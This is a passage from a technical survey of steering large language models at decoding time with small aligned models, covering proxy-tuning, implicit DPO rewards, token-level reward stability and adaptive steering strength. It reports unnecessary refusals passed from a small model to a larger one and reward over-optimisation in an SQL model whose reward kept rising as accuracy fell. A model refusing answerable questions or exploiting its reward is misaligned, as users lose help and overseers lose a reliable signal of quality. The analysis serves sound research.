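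Steering also helped outside the Qwen family and outside mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B, steered by an 8B pair, rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K but gained only 1 to 7 points on the other five benchmarks. The team suspects that the GSM8K score rose so much because the small model's training included similar problems. On three sets of coding problems, a 7B pair raised a 14B model's scores by 3 to 7 points. The team didn't report the small reasoning model's own scores in either experiment, so the results don't show whether the problem Liu and colleagues had with code remains.

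A much smaller model can also help. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a method they call ThinkLogit to steer Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model trained to reason on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the small model scored 33.1%, the large base model 35.0%, and the two together 42.5%. Because the small model was weaker on average than the large one, its own ability cannot explain the improvement, whereas the small model's ability could explain much of the Llama 2 result.

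The steered model still scored well below versions of the 32B model that were fine-tuned directly. It closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to a version fine-tuned on 800,000. On AIME 2025 it scored 19.2% against the small model's 18.8%, a difference of about one correct response in 240.

With a 7B reasoning model as its guide, the 32B model scored 35.8% on AIME 2024, up from 22.5% with the 1.5B guide. Without a score for the 7B model alone, it is hard to tell how much the combination added to what the 7B model could do by itself.

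Zhang and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model to suit the large model it would steer. They used DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, training the small model to prefer one model's correct solution over the other's incorrect one. The correct solution came from the large model in some pairs and from the small model in the rest. This extra training raised the score on AMC 2023 from 62.2% to 63.7%, but training on only one kind of pair lowered it. The average over all six benchmarks improved slightly, but the code score fell, probably because the training pairs contained only mathematics.

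The team also steered with two 1.5B models trained by reinforcement learning. In one case, the large model was already a strong reasoner, scoring 45.8% on AIME 2024 compared with the small model's 30.0%. Steering raised the large model's score to 47.5%. A weaker model can in principle improve a stronger one this way, but a gain of 1.7 points is about four more correct responses out of 240, which could easily be chance.

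Unlike ordinary wrong answers, ThinkLogit's failures involve long, repetitive reasoning. In one geometry problem, the steered model set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to solve them, and it rederived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. In a problem about a game where players take tokens from a pile, it correctly worked out that 21 tokens was a winning position, then listed 21 as a losing one. This error obscured the pattern it had nearly found, and it went back to checking positions one at a time. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the small model's steering, which keeps the large model reasoning even when it lacks the insight to make progress.

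Length alone does not explain the successes. When the team inserted "Wait" each time the large model was about to stop, it often repeated itself, and the longer outputs did not improve accuracy further. Putting a long worked solution in the prompt lowered accuracy.

The approach also extends to models that read images. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2026) steered larger vision-language models using the difference between a small visual reasoner trained by reinforcement learning and its base model. They report consistent gains on spatial, mathematical and multidisciplinary problems, enough for large models without that training to compete with directly trained ones of the same size. The steered models also checked and corrected their own reasoning. Three of the researchers also worked on RAST, so the two results are not fully independent.

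### Style, reasoning habits and knowledge

If alignment changes how a model responds but not what it knows, a pair of small models should be able to supply nearly everything a large base model lacks. Liu and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring how much steering raised the probability of each token the steered 13B model chose. On TruthfulQA, the words with the largest increases came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These phrases are ways of responding to a question and contain few facts.

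Steering can thoroughly change the large model's manner, as two responses about eating watermelon seeds show. Without steering, Llama 2 13B writes that the seeds pass through the body undigested, then invents a series of reader comments and repeats the last one until it reaches the length limit. The steered response greets the user, welcomes their interest, recommends the seeds as nutritious, adds a warning about fibre, and twice encourages the user to enjoy them.

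Liu and colleagues found that, in the equations the model wrote on GSM8K, steering raised the probability of tokens to the left of the equals sign by 0.131 on average, and of those to the right by 0.056. They conclude that steering contributes more to setting up the reasoning than to stating facts. Part of the difference may arise because the token after an expression like "9 × 2 =" is nearly certain even without steering, and a probability of 0.95 can rise by no more than 0.05. The result still suggests that the base model could do most of the sums once it was led to write them down.

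Reinforcement learning seems to change few of the tokens a model produces. Ouyang and colleagues fed 50 responses from the directly trained 32B model to its base model, one token at a time, and the base model's most likely next token matched the response more than 95% of the time. Many of the differences came where the trained model began to check a result or try another approach. The researchers take this as evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has.

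Steering raised the large model's token agreement with the trained model from 95.2% to 96.4%, which removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. A response can match on 95% of its tokens and still reach a different answer. But some of the remaining disagreements may be harmless differences in wording, since the steered model scored close to the trained one on most benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues counted words that suggest branching out, backtracking or checking, and found many more of them after steering. Their list includes words as common as "but", "also" and "another", so the count is only a rough measure of how a model reasons. They also argue that if the small model passed on only a general manner of reasoning, a larger guide would not help so much. This seems right, and it counts against the simplest version of the style hypothesis. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 22.5% to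 35.8% with no change to the large model, so the 7B guide must have contributed some skill at choosing the steps.

CodeLlama learned a great deal about programming in further training after its general pretraining. Applying the 7B pair to the 70B model during decoding helped it far less than giving it that training directly. The method can transfer a little new knowledge, as when a small model trained on recent news slightly improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events. But it cannot give the large model facts that only a large model would have learned from the training.

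The results fit the hypothesis better as a matter of degree than as an absolute claim. A seven-billion-parameter model can learn most of what chat training teaches about tone, format and avoiding toxic text. Reasoning habits transfer well between models of similar size and less well from a very small one. Later training that teaches a subject transfers least. This agrees with Lambert's milder view that the idea of drawing out latent abilities holds best for light training. Emulated fine-tuning provides less independent evidence than it appears to, because it assumes that the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning can be added together. If the two interact, as they seem to for code, the split into factuality and helpfulness is only a rough description.

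### The small model's mistakes and refusals

Mistakes the small model already made before alignment largely cancel out, as in the example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, but those it learned during alignment can pass to the large model, because the method transfers undesirable behaviour as readily as desirable behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues similarly argue that a small model with poor reasoning habits can do little to improve a larger one.

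Refusals can be a problem even if the small model's behaviour is reasonable. Developers often train chat models to decline questions they can't answer, and which questions those are depends on the model. Suppose someone asks an obscure question, and both base models begin their answer with "Sorry" 2% of the time. The small model can't answer the question, and after alignment it begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time. The ratio of its aligned probability to its base probability is 30 for "Sorry" and about 0.41 for everything else. Steering therefore raises the large model's probability of "Sorry" from 2% to 60% as well, even if the large model can answer the question. Direct training could have taught the large model to decline only the questions that it could not answer.

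The TruthfulQA experiments made this more likely, because only the small chat model received the system message that discouraged guessing. Counting factual errors, as Mitchell and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem, since a refusal contains no errors. Liu and colleagues did measure how often answers were informative, and found little sign of the problem. The steered 70B model was informative 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the base model and 93.8% for the chat model. But TruthfulQA's questions are mainly about common misconceptions, which a 7B model can often recognise. Questions that only the large model can answer would be a better test.

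## How accurately the extracted reward judges text

A steered model's responses depend on the small pair's reward, but also on the large base model's knowledge and the decoding approximation. To test the reward alone, researchers apply it to pairs of finished responses for which a person or a stronger model has chosen the better one. They add up the log-ratios of each response's tokens. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher total, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The test doesn't need β or Z(x), because neither affects which total is higher.

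The accuracy test uses the log-ratio to rank existing responses, whereas decoding uses it to choose the wording of a new one. The tests below also mostly pair a base model that already follows instructions with a version of it further trained with DPO. Accuracy could be quite different when a pretrained model is paired with a chat model, as in the original experiments, because the log-ratio then also reflects supervised fine-tuning.

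### Comparisons with an ordinary reward model

An ordinary reward model is also a language model, but with an extra layer, called a scoring head, that converts its internal representation of the whole response into one number. Developers can train it from the same starting network, on the same preferences and with the same Bradley–Terry loss as a DPO model. The two then differ only in how they compute the score.

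Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with a scoring head using three models of 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained on one collection of preferences, then tested on unseen pairs from that collection and on five other collections. Neither method had an advantage on the training collection, where the scoring head was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other collections, it was ahead in more than 90%. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

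In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. Both kinds of reward ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on new pairs, as percentages. To make the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 rewrote the responses using as little of the original wording as possible.

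| Test pairs | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The scoring head is clearly better on chat, but the implicit reward matches or beats it on mathematics and code, which neither had seen in training. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Lin and colleagues saw no reversal, possibly because they tested on dialogues, summaries and answers to questions.

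Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward relies more than the scoring head on superficial features of the tokens. The chat results support this less strongly than they appear to, because paraphrasing lowered each method's accuracy by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowered the scoring head's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. These results support the conclusion only if the original test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, and that difference explains the ten-point gap between the methods on the original responses.

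A run on mathematics is more convincing. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the scoring head and the implicit reward both scored about 97% on new pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the scoring head scored 98.8%, but the implicit reward scored 51.5%, which is close to guessing and below the 73.7% it scored on those pairs when trained on chat.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

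Suppose a question has four possible one-word answers, "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.25. Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. The new probabilities are 0.534 for "yes", 0.072 for "no" and 0.197 for each of the other two. The log-ratios are 0.76 for "yes", −1.24 for "no", and −0.24 for both "certainly" and "nope". The reward is therefore the same for "certainly" and "nope", which training didn't include, even though "certainly" means the same as "yes".

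Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training leaves the network's internal representations alone and every training response is one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues. A scoring head can do better. One training step changes its score for a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_better − h_worse),

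where each h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", the score for "certainly" rises too.

For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses, and multiplies each comparison by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same. It tends to be negative if the tokens differ but could replace each other, as synonyms can. Training that raises the reward of one response can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

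The team demonstrated this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Training favoured answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" over answers such as "My judgement: never". Test answers expressed the same views in other words, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Across four small models, the scoring head ranked all the test answers correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The formula suggests that this happens because raising the probability of "yes" in one context also raises it in similar contexts, where it takes probability away from "certainly". It also suggests that lowering the probability of "never" leaves more for "nope".

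The theory assumes fixed representations, but the effect still appeared in these experiments, which trained the whole network. The experiments are deliberately extreme, with only four training answers on each side. On the chat pairs, paraphrasing reduced accuracy without reversing it.

Other researchers had suggested a different cause, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a loop that visits each of ten points in a graph once. After training on 1,000 pairs, a 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward ranked a correct loop above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for a scoring head. The same model produced no correct loops when it had to write them itself.

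This is possible because the log-ratio measures a change in probability. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is 2.3, but the model will still almost never generate it. The result is encouraging for up-scaling because it suggests a small pair can in principle recognise good text that the small aligned model could not produce.

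### Recent benchmark scores

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to what a user asks for. Each task has four responses in different styles and a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt about armed robbery calls for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation suitable for a safety workshop with teenagers. The table compares the results of two Tulu 3 models built on the same 8-billion-parameter network with the best results from any model.

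| | Better of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO, implicit reward | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Best of the 24 | 70.0 | 49.3 |

The implicit reward scores 55.4% on a benchmark that tests whether it can match responses to prompts. The benchmark presents the same two responses with two different prompts, one suited to each response, so a reward that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50%, however well it recognised good writing. The low score shows that the log-ratio responds weakly to a requested style. The reward may still be useful in decoding, because the large base model is also conditioned on the prompt and its own probabilities can reflect the request.

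Published scores for DPO models may not show how accurate the log-ratio is. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how evaluators may assume that the model from which DPO started gives every response a probability of 1 if that model is unavailable. The score is then the aligned model's log-probability alone, which falls with every additional token. It measures how likely the response is, including everything the base model already contributed.

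### The reward at individual tokens

The total for a response can be right even if many of its token log-ratios are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In decoding, each log-ratio affects a separate choice. Suppose every token of the better response has a real advantage of 0.02 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the total advantage is 2 and the standard deviation of the total error is only 1, so the total usually ranks the response correctly. At any single token, the error is typically several times the advantage. Accuracy on whole responses can therefore overstate the quality of the signal that a decoder uses.

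*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 chat examples and recorded its token rewards for 200 samples at 15 points during training. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, were the same early and late in training. Stopping a small model's training at a different point would therefore change some of the tokens at which it steers the large model most strongly.

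Se-DPO gives each token a weight, or credit, and recalculates it throughout training. In a separate run, the early and final credits agreed even less. Of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training, 33.6% were still there at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. The rank correlation between the earliest and final credits was 0.493.

Earlier work found that implicit rewards can be disproportionately large at punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues argue that this noise reflects an early stage of training, because the ranking gradually settles. But the ranking's correlation with the final checkpoint has to reach 1 when that checkpoint is compared with itself, and a stable ranking could still give too much importance to line breaks.

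Over the second half of training, token rewards varied most where the base model was uncertain, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible tokens. The rank correlation between uncertainty and variability was 0.86, though the relationship was weaker for tokens with large rewards. This is partly because a small change in probability affects the log-ratio more when the probability is low. Raising a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 changes the log-ratio by 0.002, while raising one from 0.001 to 0.002 changes it by 0.69. The study did not isolate rare tokens, but most candidates at an uncertain position are improbable, so rare tokens probably have unstable rewards too. Uncertain positions are also where steering can most change what the large model writes.

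Giving less weight to unreliable tokens seems to help, at least in chat. With Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions, compared with 40.8% for ordinary DPO. Calculating the credits just once, early in training, gave a win rate of 41.2%. However, on MT-Bench, which includes reasoning, coding and mathematics, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

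### Scoring a larger model's text

During up-scaling, the small pair scores text that may contain facts, arguments or phrases that were rare in its training data. If the pair has learned nothing relevant, its log-ratios should be nearly equal across the candidates, and the large base model will continue much as it would have without steering. The agreement experiment shows that unfamiliar wording can also reverse the pair's preference, which is worse than having no effect.

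Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, then applied its implicit reward to responses from two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to prompts from the same collection. GPT-4 had judged which responses were better. The implicit reward was again less accurate than a scoring head. Using it to choose further training data still improved the Gemma model, though by less than using the scoring head did. The Llama 3 models were four times the size of the Gemma model, whereas Llama 2 70B is ten times the size of its usual guide.

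To guide decoding, the extracted reward arguably only has to adjust probabilities in the right direction more often than not, which is much less than judging text accurately. The large base model's own probabilities limit the damage from wrong adjustments, but only where they already strongly favor the better word. Suppose the small pair wrongly halves the probability of "certainly" and doubles that of "nope". If the large base model gives "certainly" 0.90 and "nope" 0.01, the products are 0.45 and 0.02, and "certainly" is still the likely answer. If the large base model gives each 0.45, however, "nope" becomes four times as likely as "certainly".

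The reward's dependence on surface features is also less serious during decoding, because the decoder chooses the wording. If alignment taught the small model to favour "yes" and it undervalues "certainly", the decoder can write "yes". The problem remains when the large base model strongly prefers a wording that the pair of small models has not learned to assess.

Steering results support this argument. In the ThinkLogit experiments, a small reasoning model improved a large model whose average score was already higher than its own, so the small pair's log-ratios must have been useful often enough to outweigh their errors. But benchmark gains don't show how often the pair's log-ratio is higher for the better token, or whether the large model's probabilities kept the pair's mistakes from doing harm. Those probabilities reflect what text is likely to come next, so they guard against nonsense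 better than against fluent falsehoods or unnecessary refusals.

### Length and over-optimisation

A log-ratio total can favour long responses because it has a term for every token. If ordinary tokens average a log-ratio of 0.02, an extra 300 of them add 6 to the total, which could outweigh a serious factual error elsewhere. Decoding can have the same bias, even though it never compares these totals, because steering changes the probability of the token that ends a response. Suppose alignment lowered the small model's chance of stopping after each sentence from 10% to 5%. If a large base model also had a 10% chance, steering would lower it to 5%, and the average response would grow from 10 sentences to 20.

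Evidence for this bias is mostly indirect. Se-DPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than ordinary DPO's, but Se-DPO kept most of its lead (47.4% to 38.2%) after a correction for length. A pair that includes supervised fine-tuning could have the opposite effect, because that stage teaches a model to stop once it has answered.

Longer text can also be a symptom of over-optimisation, in which a model keeps gaining reward after the reward stops tracking quality. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models trained to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. DPO lowered the accuracy of six out of ten models when the training responses contained only the finished query. In one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose and then fell during training, while the average implicit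 reward of the model's own output kept rising. Its queries became 26.6% longer, and the share that would not run grew from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one failed query, a wrong token that never appeared in the training data had an exceptionally high reward.

The average reward can rise even if training makes the model worse. Over text that an aligned model writes itself, the average log-ratio is KL(p_S+ ‖ p_S), which is positive and increases as the model moves away from its base. The reward was more reliable when the training responses included step-by-step reasoning. With this data, the average reward levelled off along with accuracy, and DPO raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

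These failures developed over many training updates. Decoding with the original formula applies a fixed log-ratio once at each token, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors, but a larger strength α increases that opportunity. Suppose the small pair makes a nonsensical token 50 times more likely and leaves every other token's probability unchanged. If the large base model gives that token a probability of 0.0001, steering at a strength of 1 raises it to about 0.5%. Greedy decoding would avoid the token, but sampling would occasionally pick it. At a strength of 2, the ratio becomes 50², or 2,500, and the probability rises to 20%. At a strength of 3, the probability is 93%.

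## How strongly, and at which tokens, to apply the reward

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning add the full log-ratio at every token. A program can instead multiply the log-ratio by a strength α other than 1, or add it only at some tokens and use the large base model alone for the rest.

### Changing the strength

With strength α, the score of a token v is

log p_L(v) + α × ( log p_S+(v) − log p_S(v) ).

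Applying the reward multiplies each token's probability under the large base model by the ratio p_S+/p_S raised to the power α. In the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the ratios were 2.25 for Paris, 2.50 for Beijing and 0.083 for the year.

| Strength α | Paris | Beijing | 1955 | Odds of Paris over Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.102 | 0.223 | 6.6 |
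| 1 | 0.818 | 0.130 | 0.052 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.150 | 0.002 | 5.7 |

A strength of 1 removes most of the year's probability, so doubling the strength removes little more. But the small pair slightly favours Beijing, the wrong city, so each unit of strength multiplies the odds of Paris over Beijing by 2.25/2.50, or 0.9, which is harmless here. If the ratios had favoured Beijing by two to one, the odds would fall to 3.5 at a strength of 1, 1.75 at 2 and 0.875 at 3, where Beijing would become more likely than Paris. A higher strength magnifies whatever the small model learned during alignment, including its mistakes, and reduces the influence of the large model's knowledge.

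For whole responses, the strength α has an exact meaning if the small aligned model is optimal for some reward r and penalty weight β. Its log-ratio is then r/β plus a constant for each prompt, so multiplying the log-ratio by α is equivalent to dividing β by α. If developers trained the small model with β = 0.1, a strength of 2 targets the model they would have obtained with β = 0.05, and a strength of 0.5 targets the one for β = 0.2. Users can choose the strength for each prompt instead of relying on a value fixed before training.

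The equivalence is only approximate in token-by-token decoding, even if the large and small base models are identical. For the question about the capital of Australia, the optimal model for β = 0.5 begins with "It's" 80.8% of the time. The optimal model for β = 0.25 would do so 96.5% of the time, but doubling the log-ratios at each token gives only 94.6%. Doubling falls short because a model with a weaker penalty would also answer "Canberra" more reliably after "It's", which makes "It's" a better opening. Log-ratios from a model trained with β = 0.5 don't reflect this improvement.

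Liu and colleagues varied the strength of proxy-tuning from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose with strength, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a little steering helps the base model address the question and that more makes it increasingly likely to decline. In the earlier example of an obscure question, alignment raised the small model's chance of beginning with "Sorry" from 2% to 60%. The steered large model would begin that way 10% of the time at a strength of 0.4, 60% at 1 and 99% at 2. Since a refusal makes no false claim, some of the gain in truthfulness may come from refusals.

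A strength of 1 is the natural setting for imitating a directly tuned model, but it may not suit every user. Someone who wants fewer refusals might prefer 0.4, while someone who cares most about avoiding falsehoods might go above 1, at the risk of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

### How many tokens steering changes

Steering leaves the large model's most probable token unchanged at most positions. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 to follow instructions, that token changed at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on open-ended TruthfulQA questions and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Chat training appears to change more tokens than reinforcement learning on mathematics did in the RAST experiments, where more than 95% of the tokens in the trained model's response were already the base model's most probable tokens.

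The changes were most frequent at the beginning of a response, probably because the first few words often determine what kind of text follows. When asked about the ducks' eggs, the unsteered model starts with a dollar amount, while the steered model starts by describing the ducks. Once a worked solution has begun, the base model can continue much of it without steering.

Liu and colleagues report that steering only the first few tokens has limited effect, because the base model tends to repeat itself endlessly once steering stops. Without steering, it may never choose the token that ends the response. A useful rule for selecting tokens to steer therefore has to find important positions throughout the response.

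The percentages also understate the effect on sampled text. If steering lowers a bad token's probability from 0.30 to 0.05, the program samples that token less often, even if a good token was the most probable both before and after steering.

### Filtering unreliable ratios

Mitchell and colleagues tested three settings of their filter, which keeps the size correction p_L/p_S from promoting improbable tokens. Suppose the small aligned model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.0001, but the large base model gives it 500 times the probability that the small base model does. Without the filter, the token's score before normalisation is 0.05, high enough for sampling to pick it fairly often.

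The filter uses the small aligned model's top-p set, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. For every token outside the set, it replaces p_L/p_S with 1. The nonsensical token then keeps its score of 0.0001, whereas ordinary top-p sampling would discard it.

The effects on up-scaled Llama 2 were small.

| Filter | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
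| none | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the results as mild improvements in factuality and helpfulness, but errors fell only at the loosest setting, by about three in every 256 prompts, and rose by more than that at the other two. One possible reason is that the filter can block the size correction both for nonsense and for facts that only the large model knows. Promoting those facts is the main purpose of up-scaling. Suppose the small aligned model gives the correct answer to an obscure question a probability of 0.03, and the size correction for that answer is 20. Without the filter, the answer's score is 0.6. If the answer falls outside the top-p set, its score stays at 0.03, and this becomes more likely as p gets smaller.

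### Adjusting the strength during decoding

A fixed strength gives the reward the same weight at a comma as at a token that decides the answer. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) introduced a method that combines several small models, each specialised in a different task, and chooses new weights for them at every decoding step by solving an optimisation problem constrained by KL divergence. The method can therefore give more weight to an arithmetic model for one token and to a question-answering model for the next.

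*On Giant's Shoulders* used 7B models to steer a 13B model with adaptive weights. This closed 96.4% of the gap to full fine-tuning when each task was handled separately and 86.3% when several tasks were combined. Proxy-tuning with a fixed strength closed 84% of the gap at the same model sizes, averaged over TriviaQA and arithmetic. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much adaptive weights help. *On Giant's Shoulders* also reports promising results on tasks the small models weren't trained on.

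Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, apply a similar idea to image-captioning models. They consider proxy-tuning's fixed combination of logits too rigid and replace it with weights that vary during decoding. They report that the varying weights act as a regulariser and significantly reduce object hallucinations, in which a caption mentions something that isn't in the picture. A fixed strength could plausibly cause such errors if the small model has learned that certain objects usually appear together and steering overrides what the large model detects.

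Adaptive weights can also favour the small model. *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents TriMix, a method for adapting models to languages with little training data. TriMix trains only a small model on text in the new language. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, it then combines three contributions to the logits, for knowledge of the language, ability at the task and model size, and sets their weights using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. TriMix consistently outperformed proxy-tuning and single models across four model families and eight languages, according to the same summary.

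Zhang, Lin and their co-authors found that success depended on giving priority to the small model trained on the language, which they contrast with the usual assumption that the large model should dominate. This fits the earlier result on code, where the small code model alone often did better than a large model steered with it. One possible remedy for such cases, based on the regrouped formula, is to start from the small specialised model and add only a fraction of the size correction.

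### Steering only at uncertain tokens

A stricter approach sets the strength to zero at most positions. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model's uncertainty to decide where to steer. Its reward comes from a separate value model trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, not from a pair of small models, so its experiments are relevant to where to steer but don't test the log-ratio itself.

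At each step, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v).

With natural logarithms, the entropy H of the next-token distribution is 0.20 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 1.10 if three are. If H exceeds a threshold, the program scores the ten most probable tokens with the value model and multiplies each one's probability by an exponential of its value. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

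Hu and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives: choosing tokens at random, by jumps in entropy, or by how far back the model's attention reaches, and steering only the first part of a response. Plain entropy worked best at nearly every proportion of steered tokens. At low proportions, steering the beginning did almost as well on harmful requests, but it soon stopped helping and made general responses worse. The uncertain tokens likewise clustered near the start of responses to harmful requests and were spread more evenly through general ones.

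In most settings, performance peaked when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. The best threshold was usually close to 1.0 for all tasks, but harmful requests made the base models more uncertain, so the same threshold led to more steering. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings, from 1 to 10, on 100 prompts of each type.

| Base model | Prompts | Unsteered | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Developers' aligned model |
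|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | general | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | general | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | general | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Steering fewer tokens did little harm to the ratings and raised one by half a point. The other differences between the two kinds of steering are too small to mean much with 100 prompts. GPT-4o is a useful check because the main judge was a reward model from the same series as the one used to train the value models. Llama's base models repeated themselves and echoed the prompt much more than Qwen's did, and neither kind of steering brought them up to the level of the aligned model.

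The models could also benefit from a higher strength when fewer tokens were steered. When every token was steered, raising the strength often failed to help and clearly harmed the Qwen models' general responses. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the value model, which does the most damage where the base model was already confident and needed no correction. Smaller value models also worked for larger base models, such as a 4B value model steering Qwen3 14B, and the best proportion of steered tokens was then often even lower.

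The same rule may not suit a pair of small models, because an entropy threshold would apply the log-ratio at the tokens whose rewards were least stable in the Se-DPO experiments.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide when the large base model is confident and unaligned. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, a base model would rarely give the four hash signs much probability. If it gives nearly all the probability to another token, the entropy is low and the program doesn't apply the reward. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can strongly affect the rest of a response.

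### Letting the small model write some tokens

Deferral also selects positions, but it has the small aligned model generate the tokens there instead of calculating a log-ratio. It therefore doesn't need a small base model, which helps when developers have released only the aligned version.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh introduced one form of deferral, nudging, in 2025. If the large base model's most probable token falls below a threshold, the small aligned model writes the next token. Knapsack approximation deferral (KAD), which followed in 2026, makes the decision for each candidate token separately. Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, describe both with the same procedure:

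1. Draw a draft token v from the large base model.
2. Reject it with probability μ_v.
3. If the draft survives, write it. Otherwise, draw a token from the small aligned model and write that instead.

If R is the total probability of rejection, the probability of writing v is

p_L(v) × (1 − μ_v) + R × p_S+(v).

The methods differ only in μ_v, which is always 0 or 1 for nudging, KAD, and the confidence bet, a new rule that Hammal and colleagues propose.

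| Method | Rejects the draft v if |
|---|---|
| Nudging | the highest probability in p_L is below λ |
| KAD | p_L(v) is below λ |
| Confidence bet | p_L(v) is below the highest probability in p_S+, minus λ |

They object to the older rules because a low probability doesn't always reflect uncertainty about the content. Before an example, a model might give "like" and "such" probabilities of 0.35 each because "frameworks like PyTorch" and "frameworks such as PyTorch" are both correct. Nudging and KAD with λ = 0.4 would reject either word and let the weaker model choose. If the small aligned model gives each word 0.40, a confidence bet with λ = 0.1 keeps any draft with a probability of at least 0.30, so it would keep either word. The same objection applies to an entropy threshold, but triggering it unnecessarily matters less, because steering with nearly equal rewards for the two words would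 leave both about as likely as before.

The deferral rule compares the models' confidence, so it can fail when the small model is confidently wrong. If the large base model gives the right city a probability of 0.35 and the small aligned model gives a wrong city 0.80, the rule rejects the right city at every margin Hammal and colleagues tested. The rule also uses no small base model, so it can't cancel mistakes the small model learned before alignment.

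### When the implicit reward fits the same procedure

Hammal and colleagues also ask whether some choice of μ_v could reproduce the implicit-reward distribution exactly. Call that distribution s. They prove that this is possible if there is a number c between 0 and 1 such that, for every token,

c × p_S+(v) ≤ s(v) ≤ p_L(v) + c × p_S+(v).

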